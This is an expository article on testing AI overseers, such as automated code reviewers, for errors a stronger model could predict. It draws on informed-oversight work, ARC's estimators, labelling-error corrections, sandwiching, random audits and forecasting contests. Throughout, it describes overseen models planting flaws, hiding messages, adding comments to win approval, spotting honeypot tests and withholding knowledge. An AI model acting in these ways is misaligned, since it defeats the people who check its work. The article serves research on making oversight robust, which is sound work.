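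Hidden messages raise the same difficulty. In one of jessicat's examples, an overseer is supposed to reward pictures of cats that contain no secret message. It cannot tell which pictures contain a message, so it has to give them all the same score, and an agent loses nothing by including one.

jessicat mentions one way out of the reversed string task, which is to make the agent generate its string in a provably random way. For example, it might have to use the numbers from a public lottery. But jessicat doubts that this would work for tasks that differ much from this one, and nobody wants code drawn at random.

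Code review resembles both versions. A failing test can prove that a change is flawed, and a formal proof can show that it has a particular good property. But usually no short proof can show that a change has no serious flaws, so a model that has planted one is like the cheat who knows *x*. The commenter expects realistic tasks to offer many arguments on both sides, which leaves open how to get the agent to reveal the arguments against its own work.

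### Reading the agent's reasoning

The most direct remedy, which jessicat considers, is to show the overseer the agent's reasoning. A record of the agent's computation would include the complete grid, as well as the cheat's *x*.

This assumes that the record is complete and that the overseer can understand it. With current language models, it is hard to meet both requirements at once. A model's written reasoning is easy to read but may leave out what mattered, while the numbers inside the network are complete but very hard to interpret.

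### Paying the agent to explain itself

An overseer could instead reward the agent for disclosing useful information about its work, including any flaws in it. The commenter objects that an agent that also chooses the work will choose work with a lot to disclose. For example, a coding model rewarded for each flaw it reports could add flaws to its changes in order to report them.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a way to discourage an agent from concealing information. The proposal assumes that we can describe a set of possible pieces of advice, at least one of which would always let the overseer detect the concealment. It also assumes that the agent correctly understands how the scheme changes its reward. Saunders lists estimating the probability of detection as an unsolved problem.

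This probability can be tiny. In the reversed string task, the useful advice is the value of *x*. An overseer that tried one random *x* per submission would catch a cheat about once in 3.4 × 10^38 attempts, so the penalty would have to be at least that many times larger than the gain from cheating. The scheme could deter only an agent that foresaw the penalty, because an agent that learned only by trial and error would never experience it.

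### Scaling the overseer with what it judges

No fixed overseer can be better informed than every possible computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation it judges. He writes C for the computation and A[C] for the overseer matched to it. The family of overseers is *ascription universal* if, for every C, an onlooker would trust A[C] over any beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to C, including beliefs that C never states. (The formula for this kind of trust is the dominance condition given earlier.)

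Christiano separates an idealised version of the problem from a practical one. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is and may involve perfect optimisation, for example a debate between two perfect debaters with a human judge. In the reversed string task, a perfect debater would name the cheat's *x*, and the judge could check it. Real debaters cannot find *x*, so in the practical version A[C] may also use C itself as a hint, for instance by reading a transcript of the computation. Christiano doesn't expect any practical version to succeed unless its idealised counterpart does, and he thinks none of the candidates he lists would plausibly succeed without some additional mechanism.

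Christiano thinks the hard cases are computations that search for any rule that predicts past data well and then apply it to new cases. Training a neural network is one such search. To predict as well as the computation does, the overseer has to learn the rule too. Christiano models the overseer as a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability and raises or lowers that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data.

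Suppose the overseen model uses a rule of thumb to spot flawed code. The overseer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rule is sound, in which case it would be right 80% of the time. Otherwise, the rule would be right half the time. If the rule is right on 32 of 40 past changes, the overseer should raise its probability that the rule is sound to 69%. If the rule is right on 48 of 60, the overseer should be 99% sure. It can then apply the rule itself, and the model no longer has an advantage from knowing it.

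The overseer can meet the standard only if it has the data and can formulate the rule that predicts its errors. Arbital treats the second requirement as implicit in epistemic efficiency, because a challenger that can consider useful hypotheses the overseer can't will sometimes make better predictions.

Christiano gives an example in which the rule is much harder to interpret. A program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers that must satisfy certain constraints. One entry is the forecast, while the others may encode accurate beliefs about other things. The overseer can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it must search for a translation between the table and the world to learn what the other entries mean. Christiano hopes finding one won't be much harder than finding the program was, because the right translation would explain why the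 constraints make sense and why the forecasts come true. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative". He is more optimistic about agents that design other agents by reasoning, because an overseer that understands the designer's reasons can rely on them too.

### When an adequate overseer still loses

Christiano argues that universality would solve the informed oversight problem. Suppose an overseer with this property sets each action's reward to the value it expects the action to have, and the agent picks the action with the highest reward. The overseer then expects no other action to be better, and so must an onlooker who still trusts the overseer after learning what the agent believes.

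In the discussion under his post, Christiano says that with this protection, the agent doing something the overseer cannot detect should be no evidence that anything bad is about to happen. He says that if the agent designs a computer with a back door that an attacker could really use, the overseer will know about it. But he accepts that the agent will sometimes trick the overseer anyway. It may get "epistemically lucky" by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right.

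An overseer fails if the challenger can tell in advance which of the assumptions the overseer considers silly will turn out to be right. A tester should not fail it for losing once to a lucky guess.

### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has tried to define unpredictable errors precisely and build an estimator whose errors are unpredictable. It considered the simplest case, in which the challenger is the estimator itself. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes the attempt in full, and the group's *Research update* summarises it. A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical program that estimates a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments people give it, even if these fall short of a proof. According to the *principle of unpredictable errors*, it should not be able to predict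 the direction of its own errors.

Suppose an estimator has to predict the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, it should guess 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for 102 could be anything from 0 to 9, so learning it will move the estimate to between 86 and 95. The average of these possible estimates is 90.5, the same as the current estimate. (The digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90.) If the estimator expected to end up at 92, its estimate should already have been 92.

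Write *G*(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of a quantity *Y* from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The *iterated estimation* condition is

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′).

This means the estimator's current estimate equals the estimate it expects to give after seeing more arguments. A related condition, *error orthogonality*, requires the estimator to expect no correlation between its error and any other estimate it could make from a subset of the same arguments.

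The researchers found these conditions appealing but too easy to satisfy in the wrong way. An estimator could recognise when a question is about its own later estimate and repeat its current one. Likewise, a code reviewer could answer "no" whenever it was asked whether it expected to change its mind, which would reveal nothing about its errors.

They therefore tried replacing the estimator's opinion of itself with an average over actual problems. An estimate *f* of *Y* is *accurate* with respect to a predictor *X* if

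E[(*Y* − *f*)*X*] = 0,

so that the error is uncorrelated with *X* in this sense. This has the same form as the earlier condition on test functions, with a tolerance of zero and a fixed list of predictors in place of everything the challenger can compute.

Whether errors can be predicted depends on the choice of predictors. Let *Y* = 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent random numbers that average zero, and let the estimate of *Y* be 3*c*₂. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the estimate. But each error is exactly 2*c*₁, so a challenger that sees *c*₁ can predict all of them.

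### Why the researchers gave up on accuracy

Linear regression meets the accuracy condition for any fixed list of predictors, because it adds them together with the weights that minimize mean squared error. But finding the weights can be too hard.

One of the researchers' test problems is to estimate the average product of several correlated random variables that follow bell curves centred on zero. With four variables, the answer is the sum of three terms, *r*, *s* and *t*, one for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Suppose one argument gives *r* + *s* and another gives *s* + *t*. Adding them would count *s* twice. In the researchers' set-up, the terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and regression gives each sum a weight of 2/3. The weights would be 1 if the sums had no term in common and 1/2 if they were identical, so choosing the weights requires knowing how much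 the sums overlap.

With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms, and the number grows rapidly as variables are added. The researchers prove that any method that could always compute the right weights efficiently could also efficiently solve 3SAT, a famously hard problem in logic. Estimating the overlap from a random sample of terms can take exponentially many samples. They conjecture that no efficient estimator can combine such sums accurately, though they are less sure that an approximate method is impossible.

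An overseer with two partial analyses of the same code change has trouble weighing them if it cannot tell how much they rely on the same evidence. But if it has a record of past outcomes, it can often learn how much weight to give each one. The tester's job is easier still, because measuring whether a predictor is correlated with an overseer's errors does not require building an overseer without such errors.

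The other test problem, estimating the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, shows that an accurate estimator can still make obvious mistakes. For a 2-by-2 table, the permanent is the product of the two numbers on one diagonal plus the product of the two on the other, so it cannot be negative unless some entry is. The estimator combines three rough estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. If the entries are independent draws from a standard bell curve, regression gives these estimates weights of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4 in the 2-by-2 case. For a table with one 1 and three 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the grand-total estimate is 0.125, so the combined estimate is −0.05, even though no entry is negative.

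This estimate is clearly too low, even though the estimator is accurate with respect to all three predictors. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third estimate gives 0, which is correct here. The researchers consider this formula reasonable, but it does not satisfy any accuracy condition over any natural distribution of tables. They rejected accuracy as a definition of unpredictable errors and left the right definition open.

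### The centre's later work

The researchers had mostly moved on to modelling the statistics of a neural network's internal activity by the time they published the paper. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the goal of an algorithm that estimates how a network behaves from a formal explanation of its structure. The explanation could be as large as the network, and no human would need to understand it. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the problem's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

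The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan in which developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator would then act as an overseer of the model, and training could exploit any predictable error in its estimates. The plan therefore calls for an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

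Such an estimator is still a long way off. The group's website lists methods that compete with sampling for estimating averages of random products. It also lists a public contest, the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve the group's algorithms for simple networks with random weights. Nobody can yet use this work to certify an AI code reviewer, so a tester has to rely on named challengers and recorded outcomes.

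### Whether efficiency is more than safety requires

Christiano objected under the Arbital article that few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. He saw no sudden change in an AI system's economic value when it becomes smarter than people in every way. He argued that the only fundamental change at that point is in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. He also thought that assuming such a system makes the safety problem *easier*, and said he was willing to assume, as a first step, something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

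The reply in defence of the article granted that the assumption is often stronger than necessary but called it very plausible for a system with enough cognitive power. The assumption is also a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will miss something a person can see. Market prices and game-playing programs are familiar precedents. The property also distinguishes a superintelligence from a corporation, which often makes mistakes that outsiders can spot.

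Christiano made his point in a debate about what to assume about a powerful AI, but it also applies when a tester decides what to require of an overseer, because many overseers have jobs that require less than full efficiency.

When an overseer's scores are used only to rank the agent's options, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, the value it loses is at most *e* for the action it picked minus *e* for the best action. As before, *e*(*y*) is the predictable error in the reward for action *y*. In the earlier coding example, the overseer overrated the concurrent version by 0.25 and underrated the plain one by 0.04, so the loss could be at most 0.29. The actual loss was 0.28. If the error is the same for every action, the agent loses no value.

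A reviewer that only approves or blocks changes has a different requirement. If it approves every change that it thinks has less than a 10% chance of a serious flaw, a challenger should not be able to pick out approved changes that are much riskier than that. Giving 60% to a blocked change whose real risk is 90% does little harm, since it would be blocked either way.

### Choosing what to test

A tester can decide how much to ask of an overseer by working through these questions in order:

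1. **Do the scores only rank options or approve work?** If so, test the weaker property that the job requires. For ranking, compare the predictable errors across the options open to the model. For approval, look for approved work that is predictably too risky. Otherwise, test for predictable errors of every kind. The remaining questions apply in either case.
2. **Could the overseer work out what the overseen model knows about its work, from what it sees and within its computing budget?** If so, test across the whole domain, with the overseen model as challenger and free to use everything it knows.
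3. **If not, would a record of the model's reasoning close the gap?** Start with cases in which the record settles the answer, as the complete grid does for the Sudoku. The overseer's probabilities there should be close to 0% or 100%. If they are, give it the record in every case and test across the whole domain. If they aren't, the overseer cannot yet use the record.
4. **Can the model cheaply prove that its work is good?** If so, restrict the domain to work that comes with a proof, and have the overseer reject everything else.
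5. **Can anyone prove only that the work is bad?** If so, limit the challenger to information that the overseer could also have examined. This tests whether the overseer makes good use of what it can see, and the developer will need some other protection against flaws that the model has hidden on purpose.

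## Obtaining outcomes to score the overseer against

To measure an overseer's errors, a tester needs a source of outcomes that is more reliable than the overseer's own judgement. If a second copy of the code reviewer decides which changes were flawed, it will tend to repeat the first copy's mistakes, and those mistakes won't be counted as errors. Some tests don't need outcomes because they measure only how an overseer revises its probabilities, but most do.

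### The joint-hypothesis problem

Economists who want to show that a share price was wrong need a model of what the right price would have been. In his 1991 sequel, Fama calls this the *joint-hypothesis problem*. Every test of market efficiency also tests the pricing model, so a failed test does not show which of the two is wrong. For example, shares in small companies have earned higher returns than shares in large ones. The market may have priced them too low, but *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a survey by the Reserve Bank of Australia, points out that many small companies are in financial distress, so the extra return may be fair payment for risk.

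Fama thought this would probably always prevent precise conclusions about how efficient markets are. He still considered the tests worth running, because economists largely agree on the facts the tests have uncovered, even when they disagree about what those facts imply for efficiency.

For an overseer, the labels take the place of the pricing model. Write *L* for the label that a reviewer or an automatic check gives a case, and keep *Y* for the truth. A test that uses labels measures

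E[*L* − *p* | *Z*, *p*] = E[*Y* − *p* | *Z*, *p*] + E[*L* − *Y* | *Z*, *p*].

The first term on the right is the challenger's real edge. The second is the part of the labelling errors that the challenger can predict. A challenger can therefore appear to have an edge by predicting the labellers' errors, even if it can't identify flawed code.

Labels from leading experts can be wrong too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution supplied by a specialist. They first marked several answers from the agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in all these cases Astra's answer agreed with the corrected one. With web search, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. An overseer that correctly gave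 the disputed answers a high probability of being right would have lost points under the original labels.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of the 152 cases they examined. The other 148 came from defective questions, wrong reference solutions or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

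Labelling errors make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve, because real errors become rarer while the labelling errors remain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on a set of difficult images. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of apparent errors were on images with suspect labels.

### When most "bad" labels are false

Suppose 1% of 10,000 code changes are bad. Reviewers catch all 100, but they also wrongly label 2% of the 9,900 good changes as bad, which adds 198 false labels. Of the 298 changes labeled bad, 66% are good.

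Suppose also that the overseer gave every change a 1% probability of being bad and that nobody could have done better. Because 2.98% of changes are labeled bad, the overseer's probability seems about 2 percentage points too low, which would use up almost all of the tolerance in the earlier example.

The damage is greater if the false labels are concentrated. Perhaps the reviewers distrust code they find hard to follow, and all 198 false labels fall on the 1,000 longest changes. Ten of those changes are truly bad, so 208 are labeled bad. A challenger that answers 20.8% for long changes and 1% for the rest appears to have a 19.8-point edge on the long ones, although its real edge is zero. If the developer then retrains the overseer on these labels, it will learn to overrate the risk of long changes, and the challenger will have a real edge.

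Labelling errors can also hide overseer errors that the stronger model can predict. The code reviewer described earlier gave concurrent changes a 5% chance of being flawed, when 30% of them were. If engineers find only one in six of the flawed changes, 5% will be labelled as flawed, which matches the reviewer's estimate, and the reviewer will pass the test.

A tester who knows how often reviewers go wrong can correct for it. Let *s* be the share of bad cases that reviewers catch and *a* the share of good cases they wrongly mark as bad. If *r* is the true share of bad cases, the share with a "bad" label is *sr* + *a*(1 − *r*), and so

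*r* = (labelled share − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

With a labelled share of 2.98%, *s* = 1 and *a* = 2%, this gives the true value, 1%. But if the tester assumes *a* is 1.5%, the result is 1.5%, which is 50% too high. The tester also needs *a* for each type of case. In the last example, *a* averages 2%, but it is 20% for long changes and zero for the others.

A second review of every "bad" label removes most of the false ones if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A second reviewer with the same 2% error rate would repeat only about 4 of the 198 false labels. But if both reviewers distrust long code, most of the false labels will remain.

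### Where outcomes can come from

| Source | Cost | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that resolve by themselves | Low | Days to years | Blocked work never runs, and undiscovered flaws count as sound work |
| Machine-checkable answers | Low once someone has written the check | Seconds to hours | Covers only what the check can measure |
| Expert review | High | Days to years | Mistakes that the experts share |
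| Planted cases with known answers | Moderate | Almost none | May not resemble natural failures |
| Tasks where experts know more than the overseer and its users | High | Days to months | Covers only tasks on which experts are still ahead |

Companies already record crashes and security breaches, so collecting these outcomes takes little extra work, and they don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. But they can't show whether a change the overseer blocked would have caused harm, because the change was never deployed. A test that ends after 90 days will also count a change as sound if its flaw stays dormant for a year.

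The longer each outcome takes to observe, the fewer there are to learn from. Fama reports that he and Kenneth French found strong evidence in data from 1926 to 1985 that share returns over three to five years tend to reverse. Those 60 years contain few separate periods of that length, and the evidence disappeared when they left out 1926 to 1940. Developers replace AI overseers far too quickly to collect even that many outcomes if each takes years to observe.

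When a machine can check the answers, outcomes are available almost immediately, but putting a task into checkable form takes work. Chandra and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors that a language model would add as a grader, so when a solution was a formula, they supplied values for its variables and asked for a number. An analysis after the final runs still revealed two questions that left some conventions unspecified, and the grading key had to allow more than one answer. In code review, a passing test shows only that the program behaves correctly in the situations the test covers.

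Expert review can cover almost anything, but it takes a lot of work. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of scanned documents that took seven annotators about two years. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic method for finding suspicious labels flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong ones, because it relied on a model trained on the same labels and the mistakes were so consistent that the model had learned them.

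With planted cases, the tester knows the answer because she put the flaw there. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make them, for a setting in which people check an AI system's output. One is to alter a correct output, which is easy in bulk but may produce mistakes that look unnatural. The other is to reuse real mistakes that somebody has already corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited to mistakes that somebody noticed.

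Planting flaws also makes them more common. If 1% of ordinary changes are flawed and the tester plants enough flaws to raise this to 20%, the probabilities from an overseer that is accurate on ordinary changes will look far too low. Planted cases can show whether an overseer assigns a higher probability of a flaw to flawed work than to sound work, but the tester needs natural cases to find out whether those probabilities are right.

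A model may also recognise a planted case and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests with honeypots, which are planted opportunities to misbehave. It cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested.

### Sandwiching

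The last row of the table is a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then show how well the group did. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does after training by expert engineers.

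The first experiment of this kind used existing answer keys in place of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people 100 difficult exam questions to answer alone and another 100 to answer with the help of a chatbot. Individuals got 57% right alone and 75% with the chatbot, while the chatbot's best score by itself was 66%. Estimated expert accuracy was 90%. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each of their two tasks for doing better alone than the chatbot, because the design requires the chatbot's ability to fall between the participants' and the experts'.

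The answer key also revealed predictable overconfidence. When the participants' combined answers, given with the chatbot's help, reached the highest confidence level, 99%, they were right only 81% of the time. Someone who knew this could have made money by betting against those answers at the stated odds.

The experts don't have to be smarter than the overseer if they have more time or information. In the other task, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so anyone who had read the whole story could serve as the expert. A tester could give a code reviewer only the change, and get the outcomes from engineers who also have bug reports from the following months.

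*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. Users who may lack the skill to check a program describe what they want in ordinary language, and an expert who took no part in making the software evaluates the result.

Sandwiching stops working when no human expert outperforms the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. The game's result still provides an outcome, but many tasks have no equivalent. *TheoPhysEval* suggests that experts already no longer outperform models on well-defined calculations in theoretical physics. A tester could use a weaker overseen model that experts can still judge, but a pass would then hold only for that model.

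### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Asking experts to review only the labels that look wrong saves their time, but it can skew the scores. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) had a panel of AI models check 4,917 items, each with a label for the meaning of a word in its context, and sent only the labels that the models contested to human experts. The experts changed 211 labels. Under the new labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. Some of this imbalance is to be expected, because a wrong label that the models agreed with would not have reached the experts and would have stayed in place.

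On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues also limited their review to questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing the defective ones could only help the model, since any defective question it had "passed" remained. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this. On a fifth benchmark, CritPt, they reviewed 56 of the 70 questions regardless of how the model had done. The model scored 83% on those questions, unchanged, when graded against reference solutions that the physicists had worked out themselves. The published score on all 70 was 32%.

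Reviewing only the changes an overseer flags can make it look too pessimistic when it is actually too optimistic. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 changes, giving them an average probability of 30% of being bad, and gives the other 9,500 an average of 0.5%. Engineers review all the flagged changes and find that 150 are bad, exactly as predicted. If the tester counts every unflagged change as sound, the overseer seems slightly too pessimistic about the unflagged changes, because it predicted 47.5 bad ones and none were recorded.

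The remedy is to audit a random sample of the unflagged changes and give each audited change more weight. Suppose the engineers review 2% of them, or 190, and find 2 bad ones. Each audited change stands for 50, so the estimate is 100 bad changes among the 9,500. The overseer predicted 47.5, so it underestimated the number of bad changes, and it missed about 40% of all the bad changes.

In general, let *π* be the probability that a case gets an audit, and let *A* be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The tester estimates the average residual over all *N* cases as

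(1/*N*) Σ (*A*/*π*)(*Y* − *p*).

*A* equals 1 with probability *π*, so *A*/*π* averages 1 for every case, and the estimate is right on average. It can still be very noisy. One more bad change among the 190 would have raised the estimate from 100 to 150, and rare events may require far larger audits.

The tester can audit some cases with higher probability than others. Yin and colleagues show that, if every review costs the same, the estimate is least noisy when *π* is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. If the overseer's probabilities are about right, a change that it rates at 4% should be audited about four times as often as one it rates at 0.25%, although it is sixteen times as likely to be flawed. The tester can also favour cases where the challenger disagrees with the overseer. But every case needs some chance of an audit, because weighting can't correct for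 cases that are never audited. The overseen model must also be unable to predict which cases the tester will pick.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Random audits consist mostly of sound work, so reviewers are likely to stop looking closely. If they can see the overseer's verdict, they may copy it, and the overseer will then appear to make no errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The tester should therefore hide the overseer's and challenger's probabilities from reviewers until they have decided.

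Hiding them doesn't remove the temptation to save effort. When 1% of changes are flawed, a reviewer who calls everything sound will be right 99% of the time. In the related case of people checking an AI system's output, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that it costs more to keep the checkers vigilant as the system becomes more reliable. They call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a company may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

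In a simple model used by Yin and colleagues, the pay needed to keep a reviewer careful rises quickly as AI errors become rarer. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs her *e*²/2, and catches an AI error with probability *e*. She earns *R* for each correct answer, and the AI is wrong in a share *d* of cases. A little more effort raises her expected pay by *Rd* per unit and costs her *e* per unit, so she chooses *e* = *Rd*. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must set *R* at 8 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, at 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and at 800 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay grows without limit under any rule that depends only on accuracy, including one that pays for accuracy on random spot checks.

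Their solution is to plant errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is 16, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. The bonuses cost 0.64 per case on average. The method works only if she can't recognise a planted case without checking it.

In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort, which is probably too pessimistic for small, well-run studies. Bowman and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with no reward for correct answers, and report that all of them made a serious effort. But each participant had a few hundred hard questions to answer, while someone who audits an overseer may look at a hundred correct changes for every flawed one.

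The tester can also use planted cases to estimate *a* and *s* for the correction formula. She mixes in some changes she knows are sound and some she knows are flawed, and calculates the estimates from the reviewers' answers on them. She then leaves the planted cases out when she scores the overseer.

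## Running a forecasting contest against the overseer

Once a tester has a source of outcomes, she can look for predictable errors by inviting challengers to improve on the overseer's probabilities. In existing forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for events such as elections, and the organisers score them once the results are known. The procedure proposed below adapts this to an AI overseer and assumes that the tester has already fixed the domain, the tolerance and the other choices described earlier.

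1. Draw cases at random from the domain.
2. Run the overseer on each case, record its probability *p*, and lock the record so that nobody can change it.
3. Show the challengers *p* and whatever else the contest allows them to see.
4. Collect each challenger's probability *q* and lock it before anyone can know the outcome.
5. Find out how each case turned out, without showing *p* or *q* to the people who decide.
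6. Score *q* and *p* on the same cases.

Drawing the cases at random stops either side from choosing favourable ones. Without it, a developer might leave out the kinds of work its overseer handles badly, and a challenger might answer only the few cases where it is most confident and score well by luck. If a challenger has no forecast for a case, the tester can enter *p* as its answer, which leaves its score unchanged.

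One way to lock a file of probabilities is to run it through SHA-256, the one-way function from the earlier example, and publish the resulting string. If somebody later changes a probability, the file will no longer produce that string. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could try likely lists of probabilities until one produced the published string.

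Because forecasts are locked before anyone can know the outcome, the contest can't use old cases. A language model may have read about their outcomes during training, and its developers may have tuned it on those cases. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models trade with real money, uses only live markets for this reason.

A challenger can also appear more skilled than the overseer because it has later information. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on questions about future events. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Forecasters see the price from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, compared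 this price with the one on the due date for 3,175 questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so copying the newer price would have beaten the older one without any skill. A challenger that reads a bug report filed after the code reviewer gave its verdict has the same advantage, so the contest should give both sides the same cutoff date.

### Predicting the outcome, not the verdict

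A challenger can predict the overseer's verdict perfectly without finding any error. Suppose it knows that the overseer will give a certain kind of change a 5% probability of being flawed. If 5% of those changes turn out to be flawed, the overseer is right and the challenger has no advantage. In the contest, the challenger sees the overseer's probability, *p*, so it gains nothing by predicting it. To win, it has to know how often such changes are flawed.

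Suppose the reviewer gives lower flaw probabilities to code changes with detailed comments. This is an error only if those changes are flawed more often than the reviewer predicts. Careful programmers may write more comments, in which case comments are a useful sign of quality. But they may stop being useful once a model learns to add them to win approval, so the contest should include changes written by a model that has had the chance to learn this.

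Scores in this kind of contest mean little unless we know what score a forecaster would get by copying. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus proposes that ForecastBench publish the score a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged. In a contest against an overseer, the score for copying is the overseer's own Brier score.

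Models shown a market price often change it and end up with a less accurate forecast than the price itself. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. According to Dominus, the typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price.

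A challenger that does this to the overseer's probabilities will lose, even if it has information the overseer lacks. The tester can guard against this by collecting the challenger's forecasts both before and after she reveals *p*. She can check whether some mixture of *p* and the first forecast predicts outcomes better than *p* alone. She should choose the mixture on one set of cases and score it on another.

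A test of efficiency has to show *p* to the stronger model, whereas a contest to find the better of two forecasters hides each one's answers from the other. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, hid its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems competing against them to prevent copying.

### Three levels of access

The interpretation of a challenger's edge depends on what information the challenger was allowed to see. The three levels of access below follow the counterparts of Fama's three forms given earlier.

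At the *record level*, the challenger sees only *p* and the overseer's past record. If the challenger has an edge here, the overseer has failed to learn from its own record. For example, if 12% of the changes that the overseer gives a 5% chance of being flawed consistently turn out to be flawed, the developer can replace 5% with 12% without understanding why the overseer's estimate is too low.

The *shared level* adds everything the overseer could have examined for the case. If the challenger's edge first appears at this level, the overseer had access to the evidence but used it poorly. It may have overlooked something obvious, or the challenger may have had more computing power. In either case, a better overseer could avoid the error without access to more evidence.

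The *private level* adds the reasoning the overseen model produced while doing the work. If a challenger has an advantage only at this level, the overseer probably lacked the information it needed. In that case, letting the overseer read the reasoning might help, but teaching it to read code more carefully won't help much.

We can see how the levels differ by returning to the code reviewer that gives each of the 1,000 changes a 5% chance of being flawed. As before, 30 of the 100 concurrent changes are flawed, as are 20 of the other 900. Suppose also that the model noted a doubt it never resolved while writing 20 of the concurrent changes, and that 15 of those 20 changes are flawed.

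| Level | What the challenger can tell apart | Best probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Nothing | 5% for all | 0.0475 |
| Shared | Concurrent changes from the rest | 30% and 2.2% | 0.0406 |
| Private | Also, concurrent changes with a noted doubt from other concurrent changes | 75%, 19% and 2.2% | 0.0355 |

The reviewer's own Brier score is 0.0475, so a contest at the record level would show no problem. A contest at the shared level shows that the reviewer neglects concurrency, and one at the private level shows that reading the model's doubts would have helped. For a fair comparison, the tester should use a separate copy of the same challenger at each level, with the same cases and computing budget.

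An outsider can get at least partial private access. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received access to the model and its raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before answering. The overseen model may have information that it didn't write down, so it is the natural challenger at this level of access, though it might withhold its best predictions.

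### Paying for honest probabilities

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. The Brier score has this property. If a challenger believes that a case has a probability *m* of being bad and answers *q*, its expected Brier score is

*m*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *m*)*q*² = *m*(1 − *m*) + (*q* − *m*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is smallest when *q* = *m*.

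Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the tester uses the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome instead of the squared difference. A challenger whose actual estimate is 30% then has an expected score of 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q* = 0.3 + 0.4*q* if it answers *q*. This is lowest when *q* is 0, so the challenger does best by answering 0%, and the tester learns only that the challenger gives the case a better than even chance of being good.

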